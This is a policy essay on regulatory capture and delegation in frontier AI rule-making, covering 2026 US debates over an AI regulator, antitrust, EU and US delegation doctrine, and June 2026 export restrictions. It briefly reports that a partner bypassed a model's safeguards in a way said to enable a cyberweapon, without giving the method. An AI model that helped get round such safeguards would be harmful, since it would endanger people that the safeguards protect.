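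Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected cost of $100 million. Tests that cost $30 million a year would halve the chance. If the developer isn't liable for the harm, requiring the tests makes it $30 million a year worse off and outsiders $50 million better off. If it were liable for all of the harm, testing would cut its expected costs from $100 million to $80 million, so it would test voluntarily. Whether the developer counts as a loser depends on whether it had a right to impose the risk.

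Liability rules are distributive choices for the same reason. Ball proposes that developers who accept oversight by a government-approved private body should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. If all the harm in the example came from misuse, a protected developer would pay $30 million for tests, and outsiders would still bear $50 million of expected harm. That might be a fair exchange for persuading developers to join, but the outsiders have no say in it unless their representatives approve it.

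Companies already decide how much risk the public bears whenever they release a model, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and they often don't state a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because it never stated how likely or severe a harm the company would accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make this decision, and better incentives, but that doesn't show that regulators are more legitimate than legislatures.

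Congress can also decide to have no rule. If members vote a bill down, voters know whom to blame, but if the bill never gets a vote, companies keep making the decisions and no politician has to defend the result. In that case, even an independent agency could give voters more control, because Congress could change the agency's powers at any time.

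## How high stakes expose AI rule-making to capture

Most decisions that shape a frontier AI law move money or risk from one group to another, so each group has a reason to influence whoever makes them. Opponents of delegation often predict that companies will steer an agency or an industry body more easily than a legislature. Theories of capture explain fairly well why companies tend to win such contests, but they are less clear about whether elected politicians resist company influence any better than unelected bodies do.

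### Why companies organise and the public doesn't

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want to be regulated because the state can subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler also compared the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned a lot of lorries, and lower where railways mostly carried goods over short distances and so had most to fear from lorries.

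AI rule-making is vulnerable to capture partly because each developer has far more money at stake than each citizen. Suppose weaker AI safety rules would save five developers $200 million a year each and cost 340 million Americans $3 each in extra risk. The public would lose slightly more than the companies gained. But a developer that can raise the chance of weaker rules by five percentage points expects to gain $10 million, so a $5 million lobbying team is a good investment. A citizen whose letter to Congress lowers that chance by one in a million expects to gain three millionths of a dollar, which is less than the price of a stamp.

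If the stakes are 100 times higher, the developer's lobbying is worth $1 billion. The citizen stands to lose $300, which is enough to care about, but the letter is still worth only a thirtieth of a cent. Higher stakes give companies far more reason to act, while each citizen still does best by leaving the work to others. Higher stakes also attract journalists, campaigners and ambitious politicians, who can do some of that work for everyone.

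The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed for both effects. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or many. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: review closed models but exempt open ones | Client politics: protect developers from lawsuits over misuse |
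| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: make developers pay for safety tests | Majoritarian politics: use general taxes to prepare for pandemics |

Stigler's theory fits client politics best, because the losers hardly notice their loss. Safety duties usually belong under entrepreneurial politics, where the theory predicts that companies will block the rule. Wilson thought such rules could still pass when somebody stirred up the public. Ralph Nader did this in 1965 with a book about dangerous cars, and Congress passed a safety law the next year. The difficulty comes later, when the public has moved on but the companies still deal with the regulator every week.

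The regulator depends on developers for information. If a developer runs ten tests, finds dangerous behaviour in two and reports only the other eight, every number it gives the regulator is true, but the model looks safer than it is. A law can require developers to report all their tests, but officials need enough expertise to notice when one is missing, and most people with that expertise work for developers.

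### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies rarely have to make their case alone. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described a common kind of alliance in a 1983 essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for religious reasons, and bootleggers profited because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the two groups didn't need to meet or like each other.

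Such an alliance can change the design of a rule as well as its chance of passing. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to install equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while mining companies in the eastern United States, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop customers from meeting a pollution limit by switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit might have cleaned the air about as much at lower cost.

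Both sides of the debate over frontier AI rules include what Bruce Yandle called Baptists, who support a policy on principle, and bootleggers, who profit from it. People who fear a catastrophe want mandatory testing, and so might an incumbent that can afford tests better than its rivals. People who fear that a few companies will control AI want open models and light rules, and so might a developer that wants to avoid waiting for a review. Yandle's theory predicts who will support a rule, but it can't show whether the rule is good.

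### What AI policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how companies try to influence American rules for general-purpose AI. It defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad laws that companies didn't influence and good laws that they lobbied for.

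They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. After asking what AI regulation should achieve, they showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

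| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and solutions politicians consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby through meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, or supply the compute it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold some facts and publicise others |
| Status | 7 | Use their technical and social prestige |
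| Media capture | 7 | Pay for content or build ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Fund campaigns, or offer favours such as speaking invitations |

Agenda-setting can work without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics. Companies know the numbers better and can produce more of them, so technical discussions favour them. Other interviewees described companies that warned of losing an "AI arms race" with China, or that announced voluntary safety policies hoping these would become the starting point for a law.

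Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Stigler's worry, that incumbents would use strict rules to keep others out, came up in only three interviews, and two of the three experts doubted it. One said the idea of regulatory barriers made little sense in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. The other thought developers weren't yet trying to build such barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker in 2026, now that the leading developers have large revenues to protect.

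Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation, so they would probably have disagreed about which outcomes counted as capture. The sample wasn't random, and the counts show how often experts considered a channel of influence important, not how far it changed policy. No general-purpose AI rules were in force at the time, so interviewees could say little about enforcement. None of them thought companies were trying to influence the design of the regulator itself, which was the main dispute in Washington two years later.

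### Companies and competing governments

A company that dislikes one government's rules can appeal to another. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models AI rule-making as a contest on two levels. Governments use AI, privacy and copyright rules to promote their national interests, and companies play governments off against each other, sometimes trying to capture the rules. Everyone then has to choose between the risk of regulatory arbitrage, where companies can move work to the most lenient country, and the risk of fragmentation, where they may have to obey many incompatible sets of rules.

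A company might ask for a strict rule because it would save money. Suppose it operates in five places, each with a different safety law that costs it $10 million a year. Replacing them with a stricter common law that costs $25 million a year would save it $25 million a year. A rival that operates in only one of the five would pay $15 million more. Both companies may sincerely care about safety, yet one will lobby for the common law and the other against it.

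Lancieri expects this pressure to produce clubs of countries with similar interests, though large differences between countries may lead to isolation instead. The article supports this with examples from competition policy, privacy, copyright and patents, and cloud computing. If it is right, part of the pressure on regulators comes from rivalry between governments. Returning a decision to a legislature would not remove that pressure, since legislators also fear that companies will leave.

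### The dispute over an American regulator

In May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, without a licensing system. Semafor reported that the White House put it on hold after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, argued against it. OpenAI supported the order. The order Trump issued in June made sharing models voluntary. That month the government also used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a new model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

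In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

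Other executives quickly supported him. Fortune (2026) listed Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

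The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had meanwhile helped develop a similar plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was meant to satisfy both AI developers, who disliked the government's unpredictable interventions, and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. The plan would have given both industries a larger role in setting the standards, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* treated agreement between the industry and the administration as likely, and argued that the body's success would depend on details of its design.

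Officials briefed Trump and several companies on the plan in mid-August. Trump and Zuckerberg then spoke by phone in the week of 17 August, but accounts of the call differ. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the call said that Trump had phoned Zuckerberg, who didn't ask Trump to change his position. According to that person, Zuckerberg said only that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's views on AI, which observers generally took to favour light regulation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, presents the two accounts separately, while some English-language versions merge them.

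The difference between the two accounts matters less than it first appears, because a company that can't stop a regulator may do nearly as well by influencing who runs it. But the second account describes advice that a president asked for, which is a weaker sign of lobbying than a campaign to block the plan.

Sacks's rival idea was a voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), he mocked Hassabis's version as one that would leave models "lined up in a queue" and said Musk preferred the voluntary one. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the White House was by then debating only how much self-regulation to have. She also saw a pattern of proposals for binding review coming back as voluntary ones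 after officials had talked to companies. The order of events fits that description but doesn't prove that the talks caused the changes, since some officials had opposed regulation all along.

The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites the same reporting to say that the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations can be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

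### A pledge and a private authority

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would have no government oversight. The companies hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

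The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't agreed whether it should test models itself, which a centre in the Commerce Department already does, or what enforcement powers it should have.

They didn't expect to include Meta or many open developers in the first round of assessments. 李 reports that the authority's standards could apply to those companies later, if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry and that open developers would have little say in its standards.

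An earlier agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a one-page pledge by the largest AI companies to have four layers of safety controls, with no penalties or timetable. On 29 September Trump had lunch with the companies' heads and came out in favour of self-regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*), and he published the accord that night. He called it "almost like a constitution", and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* described it as "morally binding".

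*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. In about ten weeks, a plan for a federally supervised body had given way to a voluntary pledge, drafted by one of the plan's reported opponents, and a private authority that didn't yet exist.

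In early December, before the three companies' target date, the most concrete new proposal came from a stock exchange. On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve standards that would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reports, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). American stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations whose rules the SEC reviews, so this proposal has the public supervision that the three companies' plan lacks. But an exchange can bind only the companies that list on it, and a developer that disliked the standards could list elsewhere.

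### The antitrust dispute

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce or when to release products. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

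A slowdown in AI development could attract support both from people who want safety and from companies that would profit from it, a pairing economists call "bootleggers and Baptists". Suppose four developers delay their next models by three months, and 100 million subscribers would each have valued the better model at an extra $5 a month. The delay costs subscribers $1.5 billion. If it also cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point, it prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so the public as a whole gains. But the developers also save money because none of them has to hurry to keep up with the others, so they would like the delay even if it prevented no harm.

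American courts are reluctant to weigh safety against competition in this way. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that stopping its members from competing on price protected the public from badly designed structures. The justices thought Congress, not an association of competitors, should decide whether competition was too dangerous. The subscribers face a different obstacle. They must show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives can call for a slowdown without agreeing to one.

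A waiver would also affect who wins and who loses, because it would take away customers' right to sue. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could advise developers that they may share test results about dangerous behaviour but not release dates or prices. That would allow most safety work and leave customers protected against a cartel. Guidance wouldn't be enough to permit a joint cap on models' capabilities, such as the one OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, because a cap limits what each company may sell.

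### Telling capture from sincere agreement

Anything the White House did about AI in 2026 would have pleased someone in the industry, so a company getting what it wanted isn't enough to show capture. Motives aren't much better as evidence, because almost every position had both a public justification and a possible private benefit.

| Who | Position | Public justification | Possible private benefit |
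|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis (Google) | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Models may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Predictable rules that a large company can easily afford |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Federal agency that can block releases | The same dangers | Rivals face the same delays |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | A light-touch regulator or none, then a voluntary pledge | Strict limits would leave power in too few hands | No delay for a company that is trying to catch up |
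| Sacks (investor) | Voluntary ratings | Reviews slow America down against China | Start-ups can sell sooner |

A better test is to look for parts of a proposal that help its supporters without making anyone safer. Charging every developer the same fee would favour large companies without improving safety, since a fee based on revenue would pay for the same tests. A rule that let the three founders approve new members would also be hard to defend on safety grounds. Leaving Meta out of the first round suggests the supporters were not seeking an advantage, because companies that wanted to raise a rival's costs would have tested Meta first. But a company left out of the first round may have to obey standards that it had no part in writing.

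It also helps to ask what a company gives up by taking a position. Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block models only weeks after the government had cut off two of Anthropic's. That is some evidence that he was sincere, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had no complaint about how the government had used its existing powers. Meta gave up very little by drafting a pledge without penalties, but someone who honestly believed that frontier AI was safe, and that regulation would only entrench the leading companies, would have written a similar pledge.

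Applying Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires a judgment about the public interest. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high will see the accord as capture by companies that wanted weak rules, while someone who thinks it is low may see Hassabis's plan as an attempted capture by incumbents, which Zuckerberg helped to stop. More evidence could narrow the disagreement. If the White House published each draft of its order and listed the meetings held between drafts, outsiders could see which provisions disappeared and after whose visit. They could then ask the officials involved to justify the changes on grounds other than who had requested them.

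### Whether delegation is the cause

The 2026 dispute counts against the view that delegation causes capture, because no independent agency was involved. The companies lobbied an elected president and his staff, and one or two phone calls may have been enough. Sacks reportedly stopped the May order with a single call on the morning of the signing ceremony. An independent agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and defend its reasons in court, so a friendly executive would find it harder to change a rule overnight.

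A legislature is harder to persuade than a president because it has many members and debates in public, but this mainly protects the public against new laws that favour particular companies. A company normally needs 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate and the president's signature to pass a contested law in Congress, but may need only 41 senators or the chair of a single committee to stop one. This makes it easier for companies to get weak rules or none, which most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared.

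Legislatures can also hand out favours without an agency's help. The US Congress writes price support for sugar into its farm laws and limits imports. A few thousand farms and some processing companies gain a lot, while each household pays a few dollars more for food. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, estimated in 2023 that the programme cost the American economy about $1 billion a year. The programme has lasted for decades, even though voters could have removed the members of Congress who kept it.

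Campaign money is an extra channel of influence that works only on people who run for office. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others started a campaign group called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and pro-safety groups did well. Spending doesn't always determine the result, but it can still have an effect before anyone votes if a legislator decides that sponsoring a bill isn't worth facing a multimillion-dollar campaign.

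Agencies can also be captured. For 40 years, the Civil Aeronautics Board protected the airlines it regulated, until a new chairman began to admit competitors and Congress voted in 1978 to phase the board out. The example supports both sides of the debate over unelected bodies. Congress ended an arrangement in which an agency served an industry, but Congress had also created that arrangement and could have ended it at any time.

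Alesina and Tabellini (2008) favour unelected officials where vested interests have a lot at stake, and politicians where losers need compensating. Frontier AI has both features. A decision about testing or open weights can be worth billions to a developer, which is a reason to keep it away from politicians who need campaign money. It can also ruin a start-up, which most regulators have no power to compensate.

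Whether an official or politicians should choose the rule depends on how much weight we give to the losers. Suppose a rule would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year and cost start-ups $100 million. An official adopts the full rule but can't compensate the start-ups. Politicians give in to lobbying and pass a weaker rule that prevents only $300 million of harm. For simplicity, assume it also costs start-ups $100 million. The politicians compensate them in full from general taxes.

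| | Harm prevented | Start-ups' loss | Taxpayers' cost | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | $500 million | $100 million | 0 | $400 million |
| Politicians | $300 million | 0 | $100 million | $200 million |

The official does better by $200 million if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Politicians do better only if a dollar lost by a start-up counts for more than three dollars spread across all taxpayers. That weighting might be reasonable if the loss puts people out of business, but it would be hard to justify if the loss only reduces investors' profits. The result would also change if lobbying weakened the rule less, or if politicians promised compensation and never paid it.

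The case for officials also assumes that companies have less influence over them than over elected politicians. In Alesina and Tabellini's work, officials want to impress their colleagues and future employers. This keeps them honest if the future employer is a university or another agency, but an AI regulator's most likely next employer is an AI company. One expert told Wei and colleagues that once AI rules were in force, movement between government and industry could become as common as it is in the defence sector. One official's reading of a line of law could decide whether a company survived, so companies would pay well for people who knew how officials think.

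A self-regulatory organisation fits the 2008 argument worst, because it is insulated from voters but not from the industry. FINRA's member firms fund it and have people on its board, but it answers to the SEC and has more than 3,000 members. If members paid equal shares, losing one would cost FINRA about 0.03 per cent of its income, while the planned authority, with three founders, would lose a third. A developer that expected a bad test result could threaten to leave, and no public agency could make it stay. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that such bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Hassabis's original plan, with federal supervision and independent experts on the board, met that objection better than the version his company and its rivals were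 planning by September.

Some of the remedies Wei and colleagues suggest would help with any kind of decision-maker. Governments could hire more technical staff, pay for research that doesn't depend on companies' money or computers, and limit the jobs officials may take when they leave. Disclosing meetings with lobbyists would show who had spoken to a president or a committee chair as well as to a regulator, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. Limits on later jobs, such as a two-year wait before joining a developer, might keep some of the people best able to check a developer's tests from ever working for the government.

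## What legislatures must decide themselves and what they may delegate

Companies can lobby legislatures, agencies and presidents, so moving a decision from one to another won't stop the lobbying. It still matters which decisions a legislature keeps. Constitutional law already requires legislatures to make some decisions themselves, under rules that judges developed in disputes over scrap metal, tariffs and telephone bills.

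### European limits

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets an EU law give the Commission power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The essential elements are reserved for the law itself, which normally needs the approval of Parliament and the Council. Chamon (2018), in *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU*, distinguishes this requirement from a second one, that the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power it grants.

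The treaty doesn't define "essential". In 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled rules on how border guards should intercept boats at sea. National ministers had adopted the rules by a shortcut meant for non-essential details. Most members of the European Parliament who voted had opposed the rules, but they fell short of the absolute majority needed to block them. The judges held that deciding what guards may do to people on a boat requires a political choice between conflicting interests, so only a full law could do it. By that reasoning, deciding how much danger the public must accept from AI models looks essential too.

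The Meroni doctrine covers bodies outside the Commission. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers a levy on scrap and used the money to subsidize expensive imported scrap. Two private bodies that the scrap users had set up ran the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won in 1958. The judges said that officials could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to another body but not wide discretion, which would let it make economic policy. They objected to how much the scrap bodies could decide, and didn't ask whether the levy was fair to Meroni.

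The court took a more relaxed view in 2014. An EU law had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Britain argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) quotes a warning from the court's legal adviser that agencies might become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". The judges nevertheless upheld the law because ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review", as quoted in Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014). ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had failed to deal with, and a ban expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

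A ban on short selling helps people who own the falling shares and hurts funds that bet against them, so ESMA can still shift a lot of money between investors. For AI, the judgment suggests that a separate EU agency could suspend a model under narrowly defined emergency conditions but couldn't decide how much risk was acceptable. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so for now Article 290 is more relevant to it than Meroni.

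### American limits

The US constitution gives legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate that power if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses it. The phrase comes from a 1928 case about a law that told the president to adjust import duties to match the gap between American and foreign production costs. Each adjustment moved money between importers and American manufacturers, but the Court upheld the law. It has struck down laws under this test only in 1935, and one of those laws let trade associations draft binding codes for their own industries. In 1944 it upheld wartime price controls that only had to be "generally fair and equitable".

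*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a programme that openly redistributes money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies, which pass the cost on to their customers. It spends the money, roughly $8 billion a year, on service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers called this a tax and said Congress had to set a rate or a cap. Six of the nine justices disagreed, because Congress had named the groups to help in the statute and barred the FCC from raising more than the programme needed. A private company estimates that amount, which the majority accepted because the FCC makes the final decision.

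The major-questions doctrine is more demanding. When an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance, courts look for clear evidence that Congress meant to grant that power. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 against a climate rule that would have moved electricity generation away from coal, and in 2023 against President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. An agency with only a general instruction to keep AI safe would therefore have trouble banning open-weight models.

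In June 2026 the court also made independent agencies much harder to create. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices held that Congress can't require a president to have a good reason for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day the court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission that wrote binding rules would lack.

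In Washington, then, when Congress leaves a decision to someone else, the president usually controls it. Congress can still make that control harder to use. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority for commission decisions. On a five-seat commission where the president's party could hold only three seats and a rule needed four votes, at least one member from the other party would have to agree. Dismissing the other party's members wouldn't help the president, because the remaining three couldn't pass a rule. But the commission might be unable to act in an emergency.

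In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. But a private body can't do everything an agency can. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the stockbrokers' private regulator, from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, and the judges thought a private body probably couldn't do that on its own. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the ruling to show that FINRA's legitimacy depends on the SEC's supervision. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning could set conditions for companies that chose to join. If a law forced developers to join, a public agency would have to review the body's harshest penalties.

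### Whether courts ask who pays

| Doctrine | What judges ask | Closest of the four tests for a distributive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Essential elements (EU) | Does the decision require a political choice between conflicting interests? | Would another rule have different losers? |
| Meroni (EU) | How much discretion does the agency have? | How much does the statute leave open? |
| Intelligible principle (US) | Does the statute guide the official? | How much does the statute leave open? |
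| Major questions (US) | Is the matter huge, and did Congress clearly hand it over? | How large is the transfer? |
| Removal of officials (US) | Can the president dismiss people who use executive power? | None |
| Private delegation (US) | Does a public agency supervise the private body? | None |

None of these tests depends directly on who gains and who loses. The essential-elements rule comes closest, since conflicting interests usually include financial ones, but it also covers choices about police powers that have no financial effect on anyone. American judges consider the size of a decision and largely ignore which groups it favours. Courts applying these tests don't ask whether the losers are compensated. A frontier AI law could therefore survive every challenge in court and still let officials decide who bears most of the cost. People who accept step 1 of the argument against delegation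 therefore mostly have to persuade legislators, not judges.

### Changing a threshold in Brussels and Sacramento

The AI Act and California's SB 53 both use compute thresholds that will go out of date. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold by delegated act under Article 290 to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions such as "frontier model", but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

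If developers learned to train equally capable models with a third of the compute, officials might want to lower the threshold to match. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute falls sixfold each year, and at that rate developers would reach that point in about seven months.

In the EU, the Commission would draft the change, consult experts from the member states and normally invite public comments for four weeks. Once it had adopted the change, Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, and either could extend the period by three more. Those three-month periods come from the 2024 version of the AI Act's Article 97, which a 2026 regulation has since amended, according to Holistic AI's *Article 97*. The whole process, including drafting, might take six months to a year. Parliament and the Council can block the change but can't rewrite it. Parliament also needs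 a majority of all its 720 members to object, so if 350 voted to object and 200 voted not to, the new threshold would still take effect.

Companies directly affected by a delegated act may appeal, according to EU Monitor's *Delegated decision*, so a developer newly covered by the lower threshold could ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The developer might argue that deciding whom to cover is an essential element. A member of the public who thought the threshold was too high would almost certainly not get a hearing, because EU courts rarely accept that a general risk affects one person directly. The right to sue therefore protects developers from strict thresholds better than it protects the public from lax ones.

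In California the department must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. A legislator would then have to write a bill and get it through committees and both houses. The governor could veto it. At best, the governor would sign it by October 2027 and it would apply from January 2028, though a two-thirds vote could bring it into force at once. Without that vote, opponents could collect signatures to suspend the law until a statewide referendum, which a rich company can easily afford. A developer could also sue, but it would have to show that the new law broke the constitution or conflicted with federal law, not just that a number in it was badly chosen.

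The biggest difference is that a new threshold adopted by the Commission takes effect unless elected politicians object, while California's stays in place, however outdated, until they change it. Even if a bill passed smoothly in a single year, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen sixfold again by the time the change applied.

California's procedure fits step 1 better, but the Commission may move the threshold only to keep up with technology. It can't exempt companies with low revenue, because that would take a new law. It still chooses when to move the threshold and how far. A year's delay could spare a developer a year of testing, and the Act doesn't compensate anyone for the difference.

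### The restrictions of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 allowed up to 30 days of voluntary testing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that an earlier version had allowed 90 days and that lobbying weakened it. The order also barred mandatory federal licensing of model releases. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company.

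The department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It barred even the company's own foreign employees from using the models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says it was probably an "is informed" letter, which lets officials impose an export licence requirement on a company privately and immediately, without publishing a draft or inviting comments. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

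Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards using a method that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Outsiders had no published evidence to judge whether Sacks or Anthropic was right.

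It was also unclear whether the letter was legal. Export controls clearly cover a model's weights, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of technology is a considerable stretch. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, but the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. A week later the department relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access to Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

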